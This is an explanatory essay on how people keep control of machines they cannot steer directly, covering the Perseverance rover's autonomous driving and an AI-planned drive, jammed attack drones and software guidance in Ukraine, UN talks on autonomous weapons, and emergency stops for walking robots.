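JPL normally sends the rover one plan for each Martian day, or sol, which is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycle. An analyst first checks the data from the last drive for faults, nearby hazards and wheels off the ground, and decides whether it is safe to continue. Planners then draw a route, software turns it into commands, and the team checks the commands before sending them. The rover usually starts driving in late morning, when its motors are warm enough, and afterwards sends back its position and new pictures for the next shift. On Fridays the team usually plans three sols at once to cover the weekend.

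The rover generally has to stand still to communicate with Earth or a relay satellite, so a person usually couldn't reach it during a drive even if the signal were instantaneous. In spring 2022, when JPL wanted to cross 5 kilometres of the crater as fast as possible, planners often cancelled midday communication sessions to gain driving time.

On some days the results arrive too late for the planning shift, so the team developed a way to extend a drive without knowing where the rover is. Planners resend the old route with new waypoints added at the end, and the rover resumes at whichever leg it had reached. Perseverance drove 699.9 metres over three sols this way, though its planners never knew exactly what had happened on the previous sol.

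### Limits set in advance

People control the rover mostly by choosing its goal, its waypoints and the conditions under which it must stop. Waypoints are typically up to 120 metres apart. Planners also mark keep-out zones, partly because the rover's self-driving system, AutoNav, detects large rocks and steep slopes but not hazards such as sand, according to NASA. Other zones protect things the rover shouldn't disturb, such as scientific targets and sample tubes.

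The rover also has limits on tilt and wheel slip. At 50% slip, the wheels turn far enough to cover 2 metres but the rover advances only 1. If the rover exceeds a limit, it stops and waits for people to work out what to do.

One such stop came on the last day of a weekend plan in March 2022. The route ran between two crater rims, which planners had covered with keep-out zones. The rover's estimate of its position gets less certain as it drives, and after about 470 metres it could not find a path that was sure to miss both zones. It stopped, as the planners had expected it might. They used new pictures to correct the estimate, and the rover then drove through the gap.

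A cautious limit can waste a lot of time. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Roving on the Edge* that JPL initially limited AutoNav to slopes of 16 degrees, based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. That was enough for nearly all driving on the crater floor, but steeper ground and denser rocks then prevented any self-driving for two months in 2024. Engineers ran simulations and raised the limit, and the rover later attempted slopes of more than 20 degrees with AutoNav on. Some other improvements needed new software, which the rover didn't start using until August 2025.

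Planners can also override an automatic stop, though only in the next plan. In late 2024 the rover reached ground so featureless that it couldn't measure its movement from pictures, and two drives ended early. For the next drive, planners switched off the usual protection and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The ground was also firm, so they had little reason to expect the rover to sink.

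### How Perseverance picks its path

AutoNav takes a pair of pictures with cameras on the rover's mast roughly once per metre. Nearby objects shift more between the two pictures than distant ones, so the software can calculate distances and build a three-dimensional map. Each scan covers about 600,000 measurement points, according to Fakti.bg's *NASA's Perseverance rover sets record for distance traveled on another planet*. The software also tracks features from one picture to the next to measure how far the rover has actually moved, which reveals any slip.

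It then assesses about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 metres of the rover, and ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness. A more detailed check of whether the rover would clear the ground takes much more computing, so the software runs it on only a handful of the best paths (*Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars*, 2026). The rover follows a path that passes this check, repeating the process as it drives. If it can't find a safe path, it stops.

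Earlier rovers had to pause for about two minutes at each step to do these calculations. Perseverance can usually do them while driving, because it has a second computer and a chip dedicated to processing images. Its top speed is only 4.2 centimetres per second, or about 150 metres an hour, because JPL chose the gears for climbing.

### Self-driven and human-planned distance

In its first Martian year, Perseverance travelled 17.7 kilometres and used AutoNav to evaluate 88% of that distance (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*). The previous record for distance evaluated autonomously was 2.4 kilometres, which the Opportunity rover accumulated over 14 years. Perseverance passed Opportunity's record for total distance on 11 October 2026 (Universe Today, *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*).

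| Rover | Total distance by October 2026 | Most in any 31 sols, up to 2022 | Share self-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit | 7.7 km | 1.7 km | About 5% |
| Opportunity | 45.16 km | 1.9 km | About 5% |
| Curiosity | 38.07 km | 1.6 km | Under 7% (2022) |
| Perseverance | 45.22 km | 5.1 km | 75% or about 90% |

The two figures for Perseverance differ because "self-driven" can mean different things. Maimone and colleagues put the autonomous share at over 90%, but in their breakdown to December 2025, the rover steered around obstacles by itself for only 75% of the distance and followed a path sent from Earth for another 23%. The higher figure probably includes ground that AutoNav mapped while the rover followed a human's path, which would fit Verma and colleagues' use of the word "evaluate".

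Better software only partly explains the gap between the rovers. According to NASA, Curiosity's team couldn't use AutoNav because it didn't avoid the sharp rocks that punctured the rover's wheels. Perseverance has more durable wheels as well as the extra computer. Perseverance and Curiosity both run on plutonium, whereas Opportunity depended on solar power.

How much of a drive AutoNav can plan also depends on the terrain. It planned 94.8% of the distance in the 2022 campaign, but JPL had chosen a 4.8-kilometre route around a field of sand ripples instead of the 2.4-kilometre straight line, largely because AutoNav could handle the longer route. The team had also cut back on science.

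The rovers can be compared slightly more fairly on a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. Tyler Del Sesto, who worked on the software, says in Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* that Perseverance crossed it in six sols of driving, "probably 12 sols faster than Curiosity would have taken". Curiosity never drove there, so the 12-sol difference is an estimate, though Del Sesto knows both rovers well.

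Perseverance has averaged 93 metres an hour when AutoNav chooses its path and 82 when a human does. People presumably take over on the harder ground, so these speeds don't show that AutoNav drives better than they do. AutoNav's main advantage is that it can cross ground planners haven't yet seen up close.

### The cost of approving each move

Suppose that a person had to approve every move. If the rover moves *d* metres at speed *v* and then waits for a round trip *R*, its average speed is

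*d* / (*d*/*v* + *R*).

At 150 metres an hour, the rover drives 1 metre in 24 seconds. If it had to wait for a 40-minute radio round trip before each metre, it would average about 1.5 metres an hour, a hundredth of its driving speed, and cover about 6 metres in a four-hour driving day. Even with the planets at their closest, when the round trip takes 6 minutes, it would average only about 9 metres an hour.

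Approving longer moves recovers most of the speed.

| Distance per approval | Driving time | Waiting time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 24 seconds | 40 minutes | 1.5 m/h |
| 10 m | 4 minutes | 40 minutes | 14 m/h |
| 100 m | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 75 m/h |
| 400 m | 160 minutes | 40 minutes | 120 m/h |

The rover averages half its driving speed when *d* equals *v* × *R*, which is 100 metres here, because it then spends as long waiting as driving. The formula overstates how fast the rover can travel with human approval, since it assumes that someone answers immediately and that the radio link is always open.

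The team usually approves one plan per sol, so the rover's daily progress is the length of that plan, unless it runs out of driving hours first. Planners typically choose the exact path for at most the first 30 metres, where they have good pictures. With AutoNav doing most of the driving, Perseverance averaged 201 metres per driving sol in the 2022 campaign, almost seven times those 30 metres. Its record for one sol is 411.7 metres, which took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025).

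Longer plans also require the rover to know where it is. After several sols of extended driving, people had to match its pictures to orbital maps and send a correction, which could take up to a day. *Mars rover Perseverance was equipped with autonomous navigation* reports that software on the rover can now find its position to within about 25 centimetres in about two minutes.

The processor that does the matching has faulty memory, so the rover runs the calculation more than once and accepts a position only if two answers agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. In the first full run on Mars, on 2 February 2026, one attempt failed and the next two agreed. This automatic check has replaced a human one, so each plan can safely be longer.

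### Drives planned by a generative AI model

In December 2025 JPL also tried automating some of the planning done on Earth. Engineers gave orbital images and slope data to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and had it choose the waypoints for two drives. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

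Claude laid out the route in ten-metre segments, revised it and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level images, which Claude hadn't received, showed them more clearly the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so they divided that part of the route more finely. JPL says the route was planned without input from human route planners, which seems a little too strong if its engineers changed it.

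The engineers also ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. On Mars, AutoNav still handled obstacles between waypoints. People decided whether to send the plan and could take as long as they needed, unlike the operator in Tempe, who had only seconds.

The ripples show why reviewers need information of their own. Someone with only the same orbital pictures as Claude might have approved the original route. Reviewers could also become complacent if the model's plans keep working, and two drives are too few to show whether that would happen.

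Anthropic says the engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time. The company has an obvious interest in that figure, and neither account compares Claude's routes with ones people planned independently for the same ground. Faster planning would mainly save staff time, because the rover would still usually get one plan per sol.

### Whether this is continuous control

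Under the Chinese code's wording, Perseverance is not always under human control, because its operators cannot suspend its operation whenever they choose. The rover can drive 100 metres during a 40-minute radio round trip, while its software typically plans only 6 metres ahead. Even if a person decided instantly, the rover would have to travel slower than 9 metres an hour for them to stop it before a hazard 6 metres away.

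Meaningful human control is a better fit. The keep-out zones reflect people's reasons for avoiding particular places, and the people who set the limits understand the machine well. This kind of control takes a lot of staff. Up to 60 engineers have worked on the rover's driving, arm and sampling, whereas Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the team between September 2024 and December 2025, and that JPL could replace only 40% of the lost staff because of budget cuts. If too many experts leave, the rover could keep driving as before while fewer people understand its limits.

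The arrangement is tolerable largely because Mars is empty and the rover is slow. The rocks in today's pictures will almost certainly be there tomorrow, whereas people can walk into an area where a military has authorised a weapon to attack. Perseverance needs 23 minutes to travel the distance that the Uber test car covered in 3 seconds, about 59 metres, and its software can use that time to check the ground.

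Stopping is usually safe for a Mars rover. When a software bug made Perseverance reset in the middle of a drive in 2022, it went into standby and didn't drive again for four sols while engineers restored its settings and collected new pictures. The fault delayed the mission, but a robotaxi that stopped in a traffic lane for four days would have endangered others on the road. A mistake can still end a rover's mission. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out, and ordering it to stop would not have freed it.

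## Drones whose radio link is jammed

Distance prevents JPL from steering its Mars rover, whereas drone pilots in Ukraine can lose control because the enemy jams their radio link. Both armies drown out the signals that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video. A pilot can see what is happening and have the authority to call off an attack, then lose the means to do so at a moment the enemy chooses.

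Most of these drones are small quadcopters that carry an explosive charge to the target and are destroyed when it explodes. The pilot steers using the view from the drone's camera, hence the name first-person-view (FPV) drone. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months that Jajcay spent as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team. By his count, enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of the team's sorties. About 3% of sorties failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least another 3% failed because of interference from other drones.

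Delay causes problems even without jamming. Pilots can face a lag of two to three seconds, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. A lorry at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in three seconds.

### What a drone does without its operator

Designers have to decide before launch what a drone will do if it loses contact with its operator. It can return, land, continue to a fixed point, or finish the task alone.

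Returning to the launch point when the link is lost makes sense for an expensive camera drone that can still determine its position. But jammers often block satellite navigation too, and the cheap drones in Jajcay's unit had no navigation aids at all. Few soldiers would want an armed drone to try to fly back to them after it has lost its position.

An armed drone that lands when its link is jammed is no longer a hazard in the air, but it is still far from safe because its live explosive is on the ground where anyone could find it.

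A drone that continues to a fixed point may fly out of the jammed area, which lets the pilot regain contact and decide what to do next. A person still makes the decision to attack, but only if contact returns. Otherwise, the drone needs another rule.

Armies want drones that can finish an attack without the pilot because this is the only response to jamming that lets the drone complete the attack as well as stay on course. It can work in two quite different ways. The software may home in on a truck that the pilot has already picked, or it may pick the truck itself.

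All four choices are forms of design-time control, but the enemy decides when they take effect. If every drone turned back on losing contact, a jammer would reliably protect the people near it. If drones instead finish the attack alone, the jammer doesn't protect those people and may prevent a pilot who has seen a mistake from calling off the attack.

### Keeping the pilot connected by cable

Some drones avoid radio jamming by unwinding a glass fibre, thinner than a fishing line, that carries the video and commands. Russia first used these drones on a large scale in August 2024, and Ukraine has since approved more than 80 designs of its own, according to Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. A signal takes about 0.15 milliseconds to travel 30 kilometres through glass, so the fibre itself adds almost no delay.

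Range is the main limit on cable-guided drones. Most reach 10 to 25 kilometres, though Russia has flown some with a range of 50, as Adevărul's *Rușii au introdus în luptă drone cu fibră optică* reports. Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that the long-range version was heavy, slow and hard to fly in wind because of its bulky coil. The weight of the cable also seems to reduce how much explosive a drone can carry. Beyond 15 kilometres the warhead becomes much less effective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 24 Канал's *За переломом у війні на користь України стоять дрони нового покоління* (2026).

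The cable also restricts how the drone can move. It can tangle if the drone circles or doubles back, and it can snag on trees. Several pilots told Jajcay that they resisted using cable-guided drones for these reasons.

High-quality optical fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, and the cable for one 30-kilometre drone can now cost almost $1,000, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, citing the Financial Times. The same cable would have cost about $120 at the old price. By comparison, a whole radio-controlled sortie cost Jajcay's team about $500 in materials.

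Over a few tens of kilometres, a cable can satisfy a rule of constant human control as long as it stays intact, but it does not make the pilot careful. Altman (2025) reports in *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* that in April 2025 Russian FPV drones controlled the roads into the city of Pokrovsk and kept police and volunteers out, and that cable-guided drones were the main threat to supplies there. A pilot with perfect control can still choose an unlawful target, so Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions matters even when the link is secure.

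### Software for the last stretch

The other response is to let the drone finish the attack without the pilot. In the systems CSIS describes, the pilot flies the drone to within sight of a target, confirms it, and hands over to software that tracks the target and steers towards it. If the link survives, the pilot may still be able to make small corrections.

At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone flies the last kilometre in 36 seconds. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, nobody can stop the attack during those seconds. A person on foot could walk about 50 metres in that time, which is enough to reach the truck.

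The distinction between following a target and choosing one is also not always clear. Drone software can search for a target again after losing sight of it, according to *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. If a truck passes behind some trees and two trucks come out, the software has to pick one, and the pilot's earlier confirmation doesn't specify which.

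By 2026 Ukraine was using software guidance at much longer range. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, describes drones that fly 30 to 200 kilometres and home in on targets "semi-autonomously". The Bloomberg report says new Ukrainian drones find and hit fuel depots, ammunition stores and command posts on their own, up to 150 kilometres beyond the front. A military specialist quoted by UNN says an operator guides a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target itself.

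These accounts are hard to reconcile with Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, from April 2026. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told the outlet that nobody had yet fielded a weapon that navigates, detects, selects and strikes without a pilot. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since a drone that "finds" a depot at coordinates someone gave it chooses much less than one that attacks any fuel lorry on a road. It may also partly reflect real change, because drone software improved quickly that year.

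### How much the software helps

The published success rates are much higher with software, but none comes from a controlled test. Altman's figures are estimates by one commander in Ukraine's Azov brigade. The figures in DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) are preliminary data from one brigade using one manufacturer's module.

| Source | Basis | Piloted by radio | With cable or software |
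|---|---|---|---|
| Jajcay | One team's own count | 43% | No figure |
| Altman | One commander's estimate | As low as 30% | About 50% (cable) |
| CSIS | Agreement among people interviewed | 10–20% | 70–80% (software) |
| DroneXL | Preliminary data from one brigade | 20% | 80% (software) |

The two software figures may not independently confirm each other. The brigade's module came from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose founder was among the people CSIS interviewed. Companies that sell the software also have a commercial interest in these figures.

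CSIS says that software makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but the gain depends on who is flying. In the same study, highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time, and the software is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times better than they are. CSIS also says that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. This is nearly the same estimate in another form, because a unit needs about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate and between one and two at 75%.

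Judging roughly from Jajcay's count, a success rate of 70 to 80% is believable for a unit like his, but only if the software almost never fails and the pilot always finds the target before the link is lost. About 37% of his team's sorties failed because of radio trouble of some kind. If software had rescued every one of those drones, and they had then hit as often as the others, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to 68%. He counts a hit only if the charge explodes, and in about another 10% of sorties the drone reached the target but didn't detonate. Counting those as hits too would raise the 68% by 16 percentage points, to 84%.

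His 43% also leaves out missions that the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming. With those included, it falls to between 20 and 30%, close to CSIS's figure for ordinary pilots.

Two soldiers who have tried the software described it to Euromaidan Press less favorably than the table does. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said the AI regularly missed targets in frontline trials, even when sharp-eyed pilots could see them. A pilot from another brigade called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that struggles with vehicles on uneven ground. Both were describing particular tests, and the technology may have improved since. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) claims that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described.

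RSIS reports 130 medium-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, based on analysts' assessments. The drones therefore often work, but their success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many were launched.

None of these sources compares how often drones with and without a pilot hit the wrong vehicle or a civilian. That comparison would be more useful than any number in the table for deciding whether to allow the software.

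### Whether people can keep control, and whether they must

Whether a person can keep control of an armed drone that an enemy is jamming is a separate question from whether anyone should use one without that control.

Whether a pilot can keep control of a drone despite jamming depends mostly on distance. A cable works over a few tens of kilometres. A radio link can be made harder to jam, but it isn't guaranteed to hold if an opponent keeps adding jammers. Self-guiding software lets the attack succeed without restoring the pilot's control.

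Engineering can't settle whether an army that loses control of its drones under jamming should let software finish the attack or not fly them. Armies also have other weapons. Most of Jajcay's drone sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit, and a mortar shell costs less than $100 and jamming doesn't affect it.

Nobody controls a mortar shell after firing it, and people generally accept this because the crew chooses where the shell will land and it arrives within about a minute. A drone that spends 36 seconds homing in on a truck the pilot has just identified is not very different, and may well be more precise if the tracking works. The comparison is much weaker for a drone that flies 150 kilometres and then looks for something to attack. At 100 km/h the flight takes an hour and a half, and whoever launched the drone can't know who will be on the road by then.

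### Limits on target, area and time

A common view is that people can control a weapon they can't contact by setting limits beforehand on what it may attack, where and for how long. JPL controls its rover similarly, and Roorda's defence of NATO's targeting procedure rests on the same idea. A commander might allow attacks only on armoured vehicles, inside a 5-kilometre square, for ten minutes. If the commander understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, these limits could satisfy the tracing condition even though the drone can't receive radio signals.

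The limits stay fixed, but what is inside the area can change. In ten minutes a bus at 50 km/h travels more than 8 kilometres, so it could be outside the square when the commander checks and in the middle of it when the weapon attacks. A smaller area and a shorter time reduce this risk, but they also make a weapon that searches for targets less useful.

The limits also differ in reliability. A time limit needs only a working clock. An area limit needs navigation, which the enemy may be jamming as well. A limit on targets depends on software recognising them correctly, which the enemy can also try to disrupt. After a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields, Russia put different paint and tyres on its aircraft to confuse recognition software, a Russia analyst told Euromaidan Press. This kind of confusion makes a weapon miss its target. Engineers can usually reduce misses by having the software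 accept weaker matches, but it will then make more false identifications, which can kill civilians.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants limits of this kind, but its 2021 position also calls for human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. A drone that searches for targets while its radio link is jammed can't meet that requirement, however small its search area.

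### Judgment, certification or command

The US military avoids the word "control". Its Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, treats a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment before launch, so the rule doesn't require a working link. Under the original 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost contact, it was not allowed to select targets that an authorised person hadn't already selected.

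That earlier rule is clear, and an engineer could test whether a weapon follows it. "Appropriate" is much harder to test, and the military that wants the weapon decides what it means. The wording allows for the difference between a missile defence system, which has seconds to fire, and a drone over a town, but it sets no minimum level of judgment for a weapon to be acceptable.

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies how people work with automation, would focus on certifying autonomous weapons through tests that show they perform at least as well as people. She argues that people make targeting mistakes too, especially when they are tired or rushed. Requiring a human to approve each shot provides little protection if the human is usually wrong. Certification has a real advantage under jamming because it doesn't depend on the radio link.

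Certification of a drone's target-recognition software may not remain valid for long. CSIS says the software needs continual updates as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. Each update produces a slightly different weapon, and the enemy will have changed something by the time testers finish with it. Aircraft engines are easier to certify because they don't have to cope with an enemy's attempts at deception.

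In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" with "command". In what Western armies call mission command, a commander sets out the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. Hepworth and colleagues would give machines a role similar to the subordinates'. They argue that a weapon that depends on a constant link is fragile, and that continuous human control gives up the speed that makes autonomy worth having. The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who borrowed from medicine the idea of leaving instructions in advance. A commander could leave them for a drone that loses contact, just as patients can leave them for doctors to follow if the patient becomes unable to speak.

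Hepworth and colleagues argue partly against a stricter version of meaningful human control than the one philosophers usually defend. They define it as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard already allows people to exercise control in advance. "Command" therefore adds less to that standard than it seems to.

The more serious difficulty is that mission command was designed for people. A good lieutenant understands why the commander wants a bridge, notices that refugees are crossing it, and can refuse an unlawful order or face trial for obeying one. Hepworth and colleagues include an assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines. The answer is "no" for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative. They think careful design can close some of these gaps. Until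 it does, commanding a drone this way seems to amount to launching it with limits, and the objections to limits still apply.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Campaigners want governments to settle these questions in a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC is asking for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. The best argument for a binding treaty is that without one, the users of a weapon decide how much control is enough, and in a war they are more tempted to accept too little. The same argument supports absolute wording in the Chinese code.

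However, a treaty would bind only the states that join it, and inspectors would struggle to enforce it. A drone that attacks a target its pilot chose can look exactly like one that chooses its own, and an army might turn one into the other with a software update. A country that followed the rules could therefore lose to one that ignored them.

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

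The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then took up the matter in Geneva from 16 November. They decide by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, but they did not succeed. Several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

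On 21 November, the delegates agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions seem fair, because states have agreed to develop an instrument after more than a decade of talks, but those most likely to use these weapons can still stop it from binding them.

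The UN expert group is also using looser language than campaigners would like. Hepworth and colleagues note that it has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows both the American and the ICRC's interpretations. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026). Ukraine could lose more than most countries from a strict rule about jammed drones, so its position suggests that it expects the limits to be acceptable, or at least that it wants limits on Russia.

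## Walking robots and the stop button

Someone standing beside a walking robot with a stop button within reach has a working means of control, unlike a drone pilot whose signal is jammed. But a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting its power with the button can make it fall on someone nearby.

### How a factory robot stops

The emergency stop on a factory robot arm uses a circuit separate from the software that plans the arm's movements. When someone presses the red button, the circuit opens, relays cut power to the motors, and spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints. The brakes need electricity to stay open, so a power failure also stops the arm. ABB, which makes such arms, defines an emergency stop as a state that takes priority over every other control and lasts until a person resets it by hand.

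Engineers sort stops into three standard categories. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, defines them by what happens to the motors' power. The last column shows how the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots uses them on its robot arms.

| Category | What happens | Use on an arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and the stop is uncontrolled | A fault, or a movement beyond a safety limit |
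| 1 | The arm stops under control, then power goes off | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The arm stops under control, and power stays on | Protective stop, such as when someone enters the work area |

A controlled stop on a robot arm is quick. Under one manual's definition, in ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, the power goes off after one second or once the arm is still. Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* gives a normal setting of 0.5 seconds between the emergency signal and the power cut.

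Cutting the power leaves a motor to coast, and outside forces affect how long it takes to stop, as Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains. The main outside force on a robot arm is gravity, which the brakes can resist because bolts hold the base to the floor.

### Why a two-legged robot falls

A standing robot behaves roughly like an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a rod that pivots at the floor. Suppose the rod weighs nothing and the weight is at height *h*. When the rod leans slightly, gravity makes it lean further, and the lean grows faster the larger it gets. If it starts at rest with a small lean *θ*₀, the lean after time *t* is approximately

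*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*/*T*), where *T* = √(*h*/*g*).

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially. If the weight is 1 metre above the floor, the time constant *T* is √(1/9.81), or about 0.32 seconds. A lean of 2° grows to 3° after 0.3 seconds, 7° after 0.6, 17° after 0.9 and about 40° after 1.2. The weight hits the floor after about 1.5 seconds, at 16 km/h.

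A robot can correct a small lean by pushing with its ankles, but only briefly. The capture point is the spot where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. In this example, it starts 3.5 centimetres in front of the ankle and moves away exponentially. If the toes are 10 centimetres in front of the ankle, the capture point passes them after 0.34 seconds, and the robot then has to step. After 0.6 seconds its foot would have to land 23 centimetres ahead, and after 1 second, 80 centimetres.

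The remote operator in the earlier timing example took 1.5 seconds just to decide, and this robot would have fallen by then. A person can balance a broom on one palm by watching it constantly and moving one hand, but a walking robot needs coordinated commands to all its leg joints many times a second, which no supervisor could supply. Software has to balance the robot, and the person can only tell it where to go or when to stop.

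Locking the joints isn't a reliable alternative. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, warns that designers must assume a locked pose is unstable (Prather and Keller, 2025). A robot that locks mid-stride can topple like a pole, while a limp one is more likely to crumple.

The average humanoid in their report is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass were 1 metre above the floor, it would release about 650 joules when it fell. They mention that it could trap, for example, pets, toddlers and elderly people.

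Standing still with the power on would avoid the fall, but that is a category 2 stop. According to *Stop Category*, by the German sensor manufacturer wenglor, engineers may not use category 2 to shut a machine down in an emergency. The restriction is sensible because a machine with live motors could start moving again, but it rules out the only one of the three stops that leaves a two-legged robot standing.

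### What happened to Digit

The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that moves boxes in warehouses. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how an attempt to make Digit safer created a new hazard. Early models had only a remote emergency stop, so the company added a safety controller outside the robot. If communication with that controller failed, Digit fell over.

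A wheeled hospital robot that brakes when it misses a heartbeat message stands still in the corridor. When Agility's engineers made a walking robot depend on an outside signal in a similar way, any radio fault could make it fall.

In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced new safety features for its robot Digit. A dedicated onboard safety computer can step in if the main control system makes a bad decision. A category 1 stop brings Digit to rest under control before cutting its power, including when the robot loses contact. The company also added a stop button on the robot and another on a wireless controller.

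Even so, every Digit the company has deployed works behind physical barriers. Co-founder Jonathan Hurst explains in Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses* that the robots are always balancing, so they could fall at any time. A controlled stop helps only if the robot can still balance when the stop begins.

At a trade show, Digit moved boxes for some time, then suddenly collapsed face down on the concrete and dropped its load, according to t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen*, the German version of an MIT Technology Review article. A spectator with a stop button couldn't have prevented that fall, and pressing the button would probably have made the robot fall sooner.

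Pras Velagapudi, Agility's technology chief, says in OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are learning to fall well* that falls are to be expected when robots do real work, and show that a demonstration wasn't staged. His view is reasonable while a barrier keeps people away from the robot. The company has also taught Digit to get up after a fall, and tests this in the laboratory by switching off the perception that normally keeps it upright (Agility Robotics' *Humanoid Robot Gets Back Up After Falling*). Getting up reduces lost working time but does not protect a person the robot falls on.

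Agility doesn't say in its account how often Digit falls or how long its controlled stop takes. Both figures would help a factory decide how close people may come to the robot.

### Sitting, kneeling and falling away from people

The usual remedy is to let the robot reach a stable position before it loses power. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes two levels of stop for Spot, the company's four-legged robot. One cuts motor power immediately, and the other makes Spot halt and sit down first. The company encourages developers to use the sitting version where possible, because an abrupt cut makes Spot drop (Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*).

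The Korean manufacturer Rainbow Robotics uses a gentler form of collapse on its four-legged RBQ. Pressing the button on the robot's back makes all the joints resist movement, much as a door closer slows a door, and the robot may sink to the floor. *Emergency Stop Procedures*, from the company's manual, tells users to allow a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre on flat ground, and more on slopes. It also warns that the legs don't lock after the power goes off, so the robot can slide or roll down a staircase. The manual discourages unnecessary use of the button because each press gives up controlled stability.

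Velagapudi suggests that a two-legged robot might put down what it is carrying and get onto its hands and knees before switching off. If that lowers its centre of mass from 1 metre to 30 centimetres, a fall would release less than a third as much energy, and four points of support make a fall much less likely. But if the half-second or one-second limits for factory arms applied, the robot might lose power partway down.

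The longer a robot takes to kneel, the more clear space it needs around it. Suppose a robot of average humanoid height takes 3 seconds to kneel and could fall anywhere within 1.63 metres of its feet. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 4.8 metres in that time, so the robot must start kneeling when the person is about 6.4 metres away. A circle of that radius covers 130 square metres, the floor area of a good-sized house. If the robot could kneel in 1 second, it would need only 33 square metres. These figures leave out the robot's own walking and the time it needs to detect the person.

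Prather and Keller outline another option, in which the robot plants both feet when someone comes near and holds a pose from which it would fall away from that person if it lost power. They also mention soft contact points, airbags and overhead frames to catch the robot. Choosing the direction of a fall works well with one person nearby, but in a crowded corridor there may be people on every side.

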